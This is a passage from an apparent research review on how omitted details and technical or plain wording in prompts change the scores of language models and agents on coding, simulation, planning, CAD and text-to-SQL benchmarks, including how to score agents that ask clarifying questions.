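Akli and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of misleading cues. In one LiveCodeBench problem, a traveller has to visit every city on a network of roads by the shortest route. A model given the full prompt used a formula that is correct only when all roads meet at one central city. Given a rewritten prompt without the line that limited road lengths to 10⁹, the same model used the correct general method. Akli and colleagues think this line and a warning about overflow had steered the model towards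 a memorized shortcut.

They examined all 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 failed with the original prompt and passed after a deletion. They judged that the deleted constraint had led the model to read its input in the wrong format in 21 cases, to use the wrong algorithm in 19, and to attempt a faulty optimization in nine. They could not identify a cause in four cases.

The control casts doubt on these explanations as a general account, though each is plausible on its own. The study's totals imply that typos and formatting noise turned 296 failures into passes on LiveCodeBench, about as many as deleted constraints did. Typos also turned 338 passes into failures. It seems that almost any edit to a long prompt can change whether a borderline program passes. With only one attempt per prompt, nobody can tell these changes from real improvements.

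Akli and colleagues cite problems that improved for several models at once as evidence of shared causes. After deletions from the prompts, 27 problems improved for at least two of the ten models, but about 31 would have done so if each model's gains had fallen on problems at random. The results for vaguer wording support shared causes somewhat more, since 15 problems improved for at least three models, compared with about six expected by chance. This could still be because problems near the limit of several models' ability are more likely to switch between failure and success for all of them. Akli and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for controlled experiments.

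### How much redundancy explains

They attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench prompt has a prose description, a list of constraints, a specification of the input and output, and several worked examples, so a fact deleted from one place often still appears in another. HumanEval prompts are less redundant, though some still have enough information for a reader to recover a deleted detail. One asks for a number to be inserted between every two neighbouring elements of a list. The rewrite says only "into the input list", but a reader can infer the rule from the example it keeps, in which inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3].

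Akli and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. On HumanEval, 60–86% of attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30–50% went to the input and output formats and the examples, which the deletions mostly left intact. Models may therefore have recovered the missing constraints from the formats and examples, but high attention to an example doesn't prove that the model used it that way.

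At least three other differences could contribute to the contrast:

- Many deleted LiveCodeBench constraints were limits on the size of the input. Such a limit tells a programmer how fast the solution must be, but often has no effect on what the correct answer is. Deleting it may do no harm even if it appears nowhere else.
- Several models were near the floor. StarCoder2 15B passed only 6.8% of LiveCodeBench with the original prompts, so it could not have lost 11.8 points.
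- The models failed 76% of LiveCodeBench attempts and 27% of HumanEval attempts before any deletion, which left far more failures that could turn into passes. As a share of those failures, gains were actually rarer on LiveCodeBench (about 4%) than on HumanEval (11%).

The average also obscures a drop in one strong model, GPT-5-mini, which lost 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench. It had 105 losses against 65 gains, a gap too large to be chance. Typos did not lower its score.

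Results on a third benchmark, MBPP, give the redundancy explanation some further support. Akli and colleagues, in their companion paper on detecting defective prompts, describe its tasks as short and informal, and the next study found that omissions lowered scores on them by around 40 points. However, Larbi and colleagues produced those rewrites and allowed more than one missing requirement, so the result is not directly comparable with the one for HumanEval. None of these studies tested redundancy directly, which would mean stating the same constraint in the description, the constraint list and an example, then deleting it from one, two or all three places.

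### The same wrong answer every time

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (July 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B choose differently on different attempts when a prompt leaves a choice open. Each model wrote up to 25 programs per prompt, and the researchers grouped programs that gave identical outputs on the test inputs. They measured inconsistency as the chance that two programs written from the same prompt give different outputs on a random input.

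Defective prompts raised inconsistency by a factor of 2.79 on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, by up to 66.8 percentage points. The largest drop was on MBPP prompts with contradictory requirements. On MBPP prompts with missing requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 fell from 79.7% to 39.1%, a drop of 40.6 points. The drop in pass@25 was still 37.6 points.

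They didn't help because the models often interpreted a prompt the same way every time. Over ten attempts at each MBPP prompt with a missing requirement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs that all behaved identically for 66% of the tasks, GPT-4.1-mini for 56% and Qwen3-32B for 50%. The shared interpretation was sometimes correct, but GPT-4.1-mini gave the same wrong solution every time on 32% of the tasks, compared with 11% for the original prompts. One unaltered MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, while the tests required the largest integer.

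Running the same prompt repeatedly is therefore a poor way to detect a missing detail. If a model gives the same answer ten times, it could still follow another reading of the prompt up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts per prompt, which would cost an estimated $391 or more for one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 378 MBPP tasks.

The newest model in the main experiments described here is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the absolute pass rates are dated. Newer models may cope better with missing details. On HumanEval prompts rewritten to delete a constraint, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 9.7 points in the April study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.0 in the July study. The July study used stricter tests and random sampling, so the change of model may not account for all of the difference.

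### Unstated requirements and the cost of stating them all

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether omitting requirements lowers scores and whether stating them all solves the problem. It used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Scripts and a language model, rather than unit tests, checked the outputs against each requirement, and these checks agreed with a human annotator 95.6% of the time.

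Each task had 20 requirements, such as mentioning visa rules or staying under 500 words. Each main prompt listed ten of them, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Yang and colleagues could therefore compare the same requirement stated and unstated while keeping the length of the list constant.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, while the largest drop was 93.1 points. The models guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases, but guessed requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather, in only 22.9%.

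The models met requirements less reliably when a prompt stated many at once. When a prompt contained a single requirement, they met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. An automatic search for the best subset to state raised Llama's average over all 20 requirements by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Yang and colleagues found the same patterns in health advice and lesson planning, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

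A fully specified prompt is therefore not always the easiest version of a task. When a designer adds details to make a task easier, the model also has more instructions that it may overlook.

### Why counting omissions does not give a scale

Paired rewrites can show how a particular omission affects a particular task for the models tested, and can do so quite precisely with repeated attempts and a control such as typos. But none of these experiments supports the much stronger claim that a prompt with two omissions belongs in a higher difficulty grade than a prompt with one. Akli and colleagues always deleted one constraint. Zi and colleagues varied the number of words, paragraphs or sentences, and a sentence may contain several requirements or none. Yang and colleagues varied the number of stated requirements, but scored the requirements separately and did not test whether a whole task becomes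 harder with each additional omission.

Their results give good reason to doubt that counting missing details would work. If one omission has no effect on the pass rate and another lowers it by 93 points, a task with two harmless omissions is easier than a task with one serious omission. In the rod task, leaving out both copper's diffusivity and the unit of the answer lowers the pass rate less than leaving out only the duration. The effects also don't simply add up, because once the duration is missing, removing the diffusivity as well can hardly lower the pass rate further.

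How much an omission hurts performance also changes between versions of the same model. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its output easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

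## Experiments that remove details from long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works in steps. It can read files, run programs and, in some set-ups, ask the user questions. If the rod task leaves out "after 300 seconds", a model that has only the prompt must guess the duration, but an agent might find it in a settings file from an earlier run or ask for it. Whether an agent can recover a missing detail therefore depends partly on what is in its working folder, so nobody can tell from the prompt alone.

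### Two grades of brief for a simulator

Ho and colleagues tested their four tiers of values on eight GEOS tasks. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rewrote each full brief at two grades, with instructions to drop values but never change them. Across the eight tasks it removed:

| Grade | Software defaults | Numerical settings | Inferable physical values | Total | Text removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
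| Medium | 27 | 62 | 0 | 89 | 20.5% |
| Hard | 26 | 53 | 105 | 184 | 50.5% |

The Hard briefs were not quite the Medium briefs with more taken out, since they lost ten fewer defaults and numerical settings.

The agent was a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running inside the coding tool Claude Code. It attempted every brief with and without SIGA, a set of aids that here consisted of a GEOS cheat sheet and a format checker, and with and without a tool for consulting a supervisor. The supervisor was another copy of the model that had the full brief and could answer only from it. This made 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 runs, one per task and condition, and the agent could consult the supervisor in 32 of them. Ho and colleagues later repeated those 32 with different instructions about asking, for a total of 64 interactive runs.

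They scored each input file from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference file. With the aids, the agent averaged 0.829 on the Medium briefs and 0.835 on the Hard ones, so removing another 95 values did not lower the score. The variation between runs on full briefs suggests a standard error of about 0.014 for this difference. The extra removals could still lower the true average by 0.01 or 0.02, but a large effect is unlikely.

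Ho and colleagues compare both scores with a full-brief score of 0.921. That number matches the average over three runs on the full set of 17 tasks from which they chose the eight, and they don't report a full-brief average for the eight alone. Some of the nine-point drop may therefore be due to which tasks they chose.

### Why the harder briefs scored no lower

The agent could look for missing values in the example files that come with GEOS. It made between 142 and 404 calls to search or read them for each batch of eight tasks. Ho and colleagues searched the examples for the 26 values missing from one Hard brief. They found the exact number for 15, including a fluid viscosity that appears in 210 files and a porosity that appears in eight. One unusual stiffness value appeared nowhere, and the other ten were settings without a number to search for.

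A match in the library doesn't prove that the agent copied the value from there, or that it could tell the right viscosity from the wrong ones. But the tasks come from GEOS's own examples and tutorials. Although Ho and colleagues blocked the reference solutions, the agent still had access to very similar ones.

The scoring rule is probably another reason. It treats an input file as a tree of nested elements and averages over the elements at each level, so a single value has very little effect on the score. For example, a file might have ten sections, one of which lists five materials with four settings each. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, one wrong density lowers the score by about 0.0025, while a missing section lowers it by 0.07. The Hard briefs removed about 13 inferable values per task, and getting all 13 wrong in such a file would lower the score by only about 0.03. A scorer that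 ran the simulation and checked the result could have found a much larger difference, since a wrong permeability can ruin the answer.

The agent consulted the supervisor in one of the first 32 interactive runs. In those runs, the agent had instructions saying that each question takes up the researcher's time and that it should infer values when it can. With neutral instructions, it again asked in one run of 32. Ho and colleagues conclude that the agent used the example library as an easier substitute for asking. That seems plausible, but these runs don't test whether the agent asks when it has to, because every brief still contained the values that only the researcher could supply. Ho and colleagues suggest a better test, blocking all examples that involve the same physics, but they have not run it.

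### Sorting omissions by what they do

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI delete details from task prompts and label each omission by its effect on agents. Their collection, LHAW, has 285 underspecified items from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tasks that need external tools), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm). For the first two, they kept only tasks that every reference model had passed at least once in three attempts with the full prompt. Models rarely passed TheAgentCompany tasks in full, so they kept those on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average.

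A language model then marked the removable pieces of each prompt and sorted them into four types:

- goals, such as the file format the user wants
- constraints, such as a cut-off date or a rounding rule
- inputs, such as which database to query
- context, such as who "the team" is

Designers can set the severity by removing one or two details and by choosing how to remove them. One task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. Deletion leaves only an instruction to change the colour. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version for "an appropriate color". On 233 candidate items from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording. An item counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents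 to confident wrong guesses, while a complete gap is easier to notice. On short coding prompts, vaguer wording did less harm than deletion, but the vaguer prompts kept every constraint.

The released items use deletion only. Pu and colleagues ran repeated trials on each one and recorded which checks the agent had passed by the end of each attempt. They then assigned a class:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
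- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, and the attempts end in different states.
- Benign: at least one attempt succeeds, and all attempts end in the same state.

If every attempt fails in the same way, a judge model checks whether the agent has correctly completed the task in the altered prompt. If so, the deletion has created a new task, and Pu and colleagues discard the item.

Three attempts give only a rough classification. If an agent's true success rate on an item is 30%, all three attempts will fail 34% of the time (0.7³), making the item look outcome-critical. At a success rate of 80%, the item is about equally likely to look benign or divergent.

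### Results with and without questions

Pu and colleagues ran the finished items with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. On the 100 MCP-Atlas items, these shares passed at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Full prompt | Detail deleted | Deleted, may ask | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
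| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Deletion roughly halved every model's score and brought the models closer together. Letting them ask spread them out again. The averages over the five models show that most of the recovery comes from one class:

| Class | Items | Full prompt | Detail deleted | Deleted, may ask |
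| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 30 | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 20 | 97% | 94% | 94% |

When the models could not ask questions, they passed between 8% and 14% of the outcome-critical items, scores too close to zero to distinguish the models. When they could ask, they passed between 52% and 76%. Another table in the study gives 42% to 74% for the same comparison, also a wide spread. Agents that could ask were also warned that the task might lack critical information, so the question tool may not account for all of the improvement.

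On TheAgentCompany, asking for the missing details added only four to seven points. The label "outcome-critical" is doubtful there, because the models passed only about half of these tasks with the full prompt and would probably have failed the other half regardless of the deletion.

### Grading by the detail or by its effect

If a designer grades LHAW items by the type of detail deleted, the order of difficulty depends on the benchmark. Averaged over the models, deleting a constraint led to the lowest pass rate on MCP-Atlas (33%, against 43% for goals and 40% for inputs) but the highest on TheAgentCompany (43%, against 31% for goals and 30% for inputs).

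The number of deletions predicts difficulty a little better. On MCP-Atlas, the models averaged 51% with one piece removed and 39% with two. But the reported percentages imply that these were separate groups of 38 and 62 tasks, and the average gap is within the margin of error for groups of that size. Testing each task with one piece removed and again with two would give a much clearer answer.

The three outcome classes order the items better because they come from results. Predicting other models' results is a fairer test. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 passed 0% of the outcome-critical items and 100% of both the divergent and benign ones, which is the pattern one would see if the labels came from its own trials. The other three models averaged 37%, 86% and 94% on these classes respectively, so the order carried over. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the outcome-critical items without asking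 anything, so whether a detail is critical depends partly on the agent.

This also makes it risky to compare models on these items, as it is whenever grades come from model results. GPT-5.2's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, while no other model gained more than four points. The whole rise came from the 31 outcome-critical items. If Pu and colleagues had selected those items because GPT-5.2 failed them three times, it would probably have passed some of them in another three attempts without asking anything.

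### Supplying the missing detail directly

How much an agent gains from asking depends on whether it notices the missing detail, asks a useful question and applies the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the first two steps. The researchers took 84 LHAW items, disabled the question tool and sent the missing detail as a message partway through the task. They also ran each item with the full prompt, and with the incomplete prompt and no added information, for comparison.

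In the MCP-Atlas tests of missing goals, agents passed 80% of the time with the full prompt and 40% when they never received the goal. They passed 78% of the time when they received it a tenth of the way through the task, but 50% when they received it three tenths of the way through. In the tests of missing inputs, agents passed 57% of the time with the full prompt, 33% when they never received the inputs, 46% when they received them early, and 36% when they received them three tenths of the way or halfway through.

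The difference makes sense. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look. In another of the tasks, the user wants a CSV file but the agent produces JSON, and exploring wouldn't reveal which format the user wanted. But the steep decline for goals comes from only 18 model-item pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents still benefited from receiving the goal nine tenths of the way through, passing 71% of the time compared with 46% without it.

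The full-prompt runs also show that some items cannot measure the effect of an omission. When the missing detail was a constraint, agents passed 12% of the time on MCP-Atlas and never on TheAgentCompany, with or without the detail. If a benchmark reported only the underspecified versions, readers would mistake these for good hard items.

### Grading a missing fact by what it would change

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes, in which a person or simulated operator holds facts missing from the agent's records. An optimization program calculates how much each missing fact could matter, so the labels are not based on agents' results.

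A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best. The value of a hidden fact h is its regret:

regret = min over plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true)

Regret is the loss the agent risks even with the safest plan when it doesn't know the missing detail h. Suppose the cheapest routes cost 100 if no driver has a deadline and 120 if one driver must return by 10:00. A cautious agent can choose the 120 plan, which works either way. If the driver has no deadline, that plan costs 20% more than necessary, so the regret is 0.2. If the same routes are best with or without the deadline, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask about it.

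Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, a vehicle's return time has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other hidden facts. The regret for a limit on ride length rises from 0 to 0.141 between the same two conditions. Adding a fixed number of points per omission would be wrong for both facts. Regret is also incomplete as a difficulty grade, because it measures how much is at stake but not how likely an agent is to overlook the fact.

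Tang and colleagues tested four recent models on two versions of every task, one that supplied all the facts and one in which the agent had to ask for them. The average losses of the first plan on the 8 easiest tasks and on 17 large ones were:

| Tasks and information | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, all facts given | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
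| Easy, must ask | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Large, all facts given | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Large, must ask | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the easy tasks, hiding facts separated four models that had all scored perfectly with every fact provided. On the large tasks, hiding facts made the models harder to tell apart, because they differed clearly when they had all the facts but nearly all their plans failed when they had to ask. Each result comes from a single run on a small set of tasks, but the differences are large. They suggest that designers who want to separate models by omitting facts should do so in tasks the models can otherwise solve.

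Many benchmarks instead leave out details only in their hardest tasks. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a phone. Its top tier of 20 tasks adds underspecified requests and also scatters the evidence across four to seven apps. The strongest model overall, Qwen3.8-Max, passed 53% of the third tier and 10% of the top one, but it is unclear how much of that drop comes from the missing details. Four of the eight models passed none of the top-tier tasks, though partial credit still separated some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 35% of the subtasks on average, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 8%.

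### Scoring when the right response is a question

Suppose the duration is missing from the rod task and from every file in the folder. A scorer that checks only the final temperature would fail an agent that stops to ask for the duration and pass one that guesses 300 seconds. To score this item fairly, the benchmark has to supply the duration when the agent asks and let it continue.

The answers to an agent's questions need limits, or the agent could recover everything with a single request for "any missing details". Pu and colleagues tell their simulated user to answer only questions about the deleted details. Tang and colleagues' operator answers only questions that concern a specific object, such as "When must vehicle 1 be back?"

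Simulated users can also be too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the fact in 48% of such replies.

Benchmarks should score the first plan separately, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is missing. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 after up to two rejections. The other three models had losses between 0.60 and 0.82 on the first plan, but between 0.42 and 0.45 on the final one. Scoring only the final plan would have hidden most of the difference in how well those three asked questions.

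Agents should be penalized for unnecessary questions, and detecting these requires controls. Tang and colleagues pair many important facts with a "twin", which is a similar fact about another object and doesn't affect the best plan. Before their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than an agent that asks at random. In LHAW, benign items serve as controls. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas trials, although a fifth of the items were benign.

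Pu and colleagues measure efficiency as the points gained per question asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points by asking, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07. This ratio is a poor score by itself because it tends to be higher for agents that rarely ask. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio, 0.24, but gained 4.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 points with a ratio of 0.08.

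The instructions have a large effect on how often agents ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. A benchmark therefore needs to give every agent the same description of how willing the user is to answer questions. Even then, results may not be comparable between studies. With almost the same instructions, Sonnet asked questions in 79% of Pu and colleagues' trials on TheAgentCompany and in 23% of Gulati and colleagues' sessions on a subset of its tasks.

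Obtaining a detail and using it are separate skills. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether agents ask about a user's standing rules in time to apply them in later tasks. The eight agents used the missing rules well when given them, gaining 62.1 to 76.6 points in accuracy, but they seldom obtained the rules themselves, even when forced to ask questions.

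## Experiments that change the vocabulary of a request

A request can contain every detail a solver needs and still be hard because of its words. Suppose a version of the rod task has "Dirichlet boundaries at 0 °C". Turning this phrase into a working simulation takes four steps:

1. Recognise "Dirichlet" as a technical term.
2. Recall what it denotes, here a fixed temperature.
3. Find the function or parameter that fixes a temperature in the simulation software.
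4. Use it correctly, at both ends and with the right value and unit.

Plain wording makes the first two steps easy but can add other work. If the ends of the rod "sit in melting ice", the words are familiar, but the solver has to infer that the temperature is 0 °C and stays there. The specialist phrase is precise but may be unfamiliar. Either version can be harder, so a designer who raises the grade for specialist terms is guessing.

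### Text2CAD's four levels

In computer-aided design (CAD), engineers often build a part by drawing a flat outline and stretching, or extruding, it into a solid. Khan, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Text2CAD*, produced four descriptions of each of about 170,000 such parts. One model described pictures of the part, and another combined these descriptions with the design data to write instructions at several levels:

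- Abstract: the overall shape only, such as two concentric cylinders.
- Beginner: a simplified account of the design steps, without jargon or complex measurements.
- Intermediate: a general geometric description with some of the details.
- Expert: precise geometry with relative measurements.

These names describe the intended user, not the difficulty. The expert prompt has the most technical wording, which should make it harder, but it also has the most measurements, which should make it easier. A difference in scores between two levels shows only the net effect. *ExpConCAD* (2026) also describes the levels as running from vague shapes to individual modelling steps, which is a third difference between them.

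Separating vocabulary from measurements takes four versions of each part. For a flat ring, they could be:

| Wording | Sizes omitted | Sizes given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Make a flat ring. | Make a flat ring 20 mm across and 3 mm thick, with a 10 mm hole. |
| Technical | Sketch two concentric circles and extrude the annulus. | Sketch concentric circles of radius 10 mm and 5 mm and extrude the annulus by 3 mm. |

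Text2CAD's levels run roughly from the top left of this table to the bottom right. The other two corners are missing.

Khan and colleagues scored the parameters of the generated parts only for expert prompts, because those correspond most closely to a single reference design. For all four levels of prompt, they asked GPT-4V whether their own system or an adapted version of an older one, DeepCAD, had followed the prompt better. GPT-4V chose their system for 52% of abstract prompts, 48% of beginner, 59% of intermediate and 63% of expert prompts. Five CAD designers showed a similar trend on a much smaller sample.

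Because the results are preferences rather than pass rates, an even split on abstract prompts could mean that both systems did well or that both did badly. The results suggest that detailed prompts separated these two systems better, but they can't show whether the measurements or the technical wording in those prompts made the difference.

### How 2026 studies use the levels

Researchers still use Text2CAD, but they choose different levels of description. Yan, He and colleagues (2026), in *RA-CAD*, use only the intermediate descriptions because they think real users describe what they want in general terms and rarely give specific parameters. *TOOLCAD* (2026) uses mainly the expert descriptions, on the grounds that long, precise instructions are closer to industrial standards. Both choices are reasonable, but comparing the two studies' Text2CAD scores is of little use.

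*ARTISANCAD* (2026) reports results for the same agent with expert and intermediate prompts. The measure is Chamfer distance, which reflects the average gap between the surfaces of the generated and reference parts. Over 100 test cases, the mean distance (multiplied by 1,000) was 10.38 with expert prompts and 14.83 with intermediate ones, and the medians were 0.96 and 2.45. The expert prompts were therefore easier, and any difficulty their technical wording added was smaller than the benefit of their extra information.

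The agent did better on intermediate prompts when it first wrote a structured plan of the modelling steps. The mean fell to 9.88, slightly better than the expert result without a plan. But a few badly wrong shapes can dominate a mean, and the median fell only to 2.12, still more than twice the expert figure. We would expect this if planning helps the agent put the steps in a sensible order without providing the missing sizes.

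With a different scoring rule, the order of the levels reverses. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, used 200 parts that each have an abstract prompt and a detailed one. They gave each prompt its own set of automatic tests, which check only what that prompt requires. A part passes if it satisfies all of them. With models that could run their code and correct errors, the pass rates were:

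| Model | Abstract prompt | Detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 58.0% |

A request for "a table" is easy to satisfy if any table will do, but hard if the result must match a particular table whose size isn't stated. Comparing every output with a single reference therefore penalizes vague prompts, while testing each output only against what its prompt asks for makes detailed prompts harder to satisfy. The abstract tests were also a little more lenient, catching 73% of the faults in deliberately faulty parts that were not used to refine the tests, compared with 79% for the detailed tests.

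Neither kind of prompt was better at separating all the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2 on the detailed prompts and two points higher on the abstract ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored 5.5 points lower than Qwen3-Coder on the detailed prompts and more than 20 points lower on the abstract ones.

### The same part in lay and expert words

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Text2CAD-Bench*, came closer to changing the wording alone. They wrote two prompts for each of 600 parts and aimed to state every measurement in both. The lay version describes how the part looks, and the expert version lists the commands that build it. Models wrote programs in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, with up to three retries after an error. The average shares of parts for which six general-purpose models produced no valid shape were:

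| Geometry | Lay wording | Expert wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic shapes | 17% | 25% |
| Several standard features | 30% | 41% |
| Advanced features | 79% | 81% |

These averages leave out a seventh model, Gemini 3 Flash, because its published failure rates repeat exactly between levels in two places, which looks like a copying error.

Lay wording was clearly easier for the first two kinds of part. For advanced features, Wang and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks or reverses, because a list of commands conveys complex construction better than a description of how the part looks. The reversal is doubtful. Four of the six models had a lower Chamfer distance with expert wording, but Wang and colleagues calculated it only for the programs that ran, 7% to 32% of the total. MiniMax M2.1's large improvement comes from comparing the 9% of parts it managed with lay wording to the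 11% it managed with expert wording, and these may be mostly different parts.

The advantage of lay wording on simpler parts could also come from how the prompts were tuned. The lay prompts follow a fixed order, from overall shape to local features to fine details and back to the overall shape. Wang and colleagues chose that order because it gave the best results in preliminary experiments. They adapted the expert format from Text2CAD and don't report tuning it in the same way.

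Their own example of a matched pair shows how hard it is to keep the content constant. Both prompts describe a box 80 mm long and 50 mm wide with a round hole in the top. The lay prompt puts the hole's centre 20 mm from the shorter edge and leaves the reader to assume that it is centred across the width. The expert prompt puts it at (20 mm, 25 mm) from the "face origin". The two prompts agree if the origin is a corner, but if it is the middle of the face, a common convention in CAD software, the hole's centre is on the edge of the box. The expert prompt also gives the box a corner radius of 5 mm, which the lay prompt does not mention. A model that knows every technical term could still fail the expert version because of these differences.

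The vocabulary of the output matters too. When Wang and colleagues had models write lower-level CAD commands instead of CadQuery, failures on basic shapes with lay prompts rose from 11% to 32% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 67% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The requests were the same, so the extra difficulty came from finding and using the right commands. Yan and colleagues report high failure rates, between 36% and 70%, for six general-purpose models on intermediate prompts. Output vocabulary may explain some of these failures, because the models had to write in a specialised notation after seeing eight examples. RA-CAD, which Yan and colleagues trained on the notation and allowed up to five rounds of revision, failed 0.9% of the time.

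### Synonyms and missing knowledge in database questions

Researchers who study database queries have tested the effect of vocabulary for longer. In their tasks, a model turns an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The model can easily match a question about each singer's "country" to a column called "country", but if the question uses "nation", the model has to know that the two words mean the same thing here.

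*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spider-Syn, a version of the Spider benchmark in which hand-picked synonyms replace the words in questions that match table and column names. The accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT, a strong system at the time, fell from about 70% on Spider to about 48% on Spider-Syn. A companion paper from the same year, *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization* (Gan, Chen and Purver), introduced Spider-DK, whose questions require a little domain knowledge. For example, a question may ask for full names when the table stores first and last names separately. The same system scored about 41% on Spider-DK.

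BIRD, a larger benchmark that Li, Hui and colleagues released in 2023, attaches a note of "evidence" to its questions. A note might explain which two columns to divide to get a school's free-meal eligibility rate. On the development set, GPT-4 answered about 31% of the questions correctly without the notes and 46% with them.

Only Spider-Syn is mainly a test of vocabulary. Removing a BIRD note takes away a fact as well as an explanation of a term, so it also leaves out a detail, which the model may or may not be able to recover from the database. The size of the effects is probably a poor guide to current models. The 2021 systems had learned from Spider's training questions, which often repeat the column names, so a synonym also broke a pattern they relied on. A model trained on much more text is likely to know that "nation" can mean "country".

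The newer *TrustDABench* (2026) changes the column names rather than the question or the data. Its rules are useful for any benchmark that changes vocabulary. The old and new names must refer to the same concept, with the same scope, level of detail, time basis and unit, and the new name must not create a second plausible match. Under its "coexistence test", two names are not synonyms if both could naturally appear as separate columns in one table. "Supplier" and "service provider" fail this test. "End temperature" and "air temperature" in the rod task would also fail, because an engineer might record both.

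### Testing the steps separately

When a model fails a reworded task, the result alone doesn't show which of the four steps went wrong. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested two abilities close to the first two steps, using terms from medical records. In one test, the model chose the correct definition of a term from five options. In the other, it decided whether a term was jargon in its context, since a word such as "tears" can be ordinary or medical. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical text:

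| Test | General model | Medical model | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Spotting jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The difference on definitions is within the margin of error, but the difference on spotting jargon is not. Medical training seems to have made the model more likely to label terms as jargon. It got 368 items wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The general model got 197 items wrong that the medical model got right, and in 196 of them it had missed a piece of jargon. The two models may therefore have much the same knowledge of the terms but different thresholds for applying the label.

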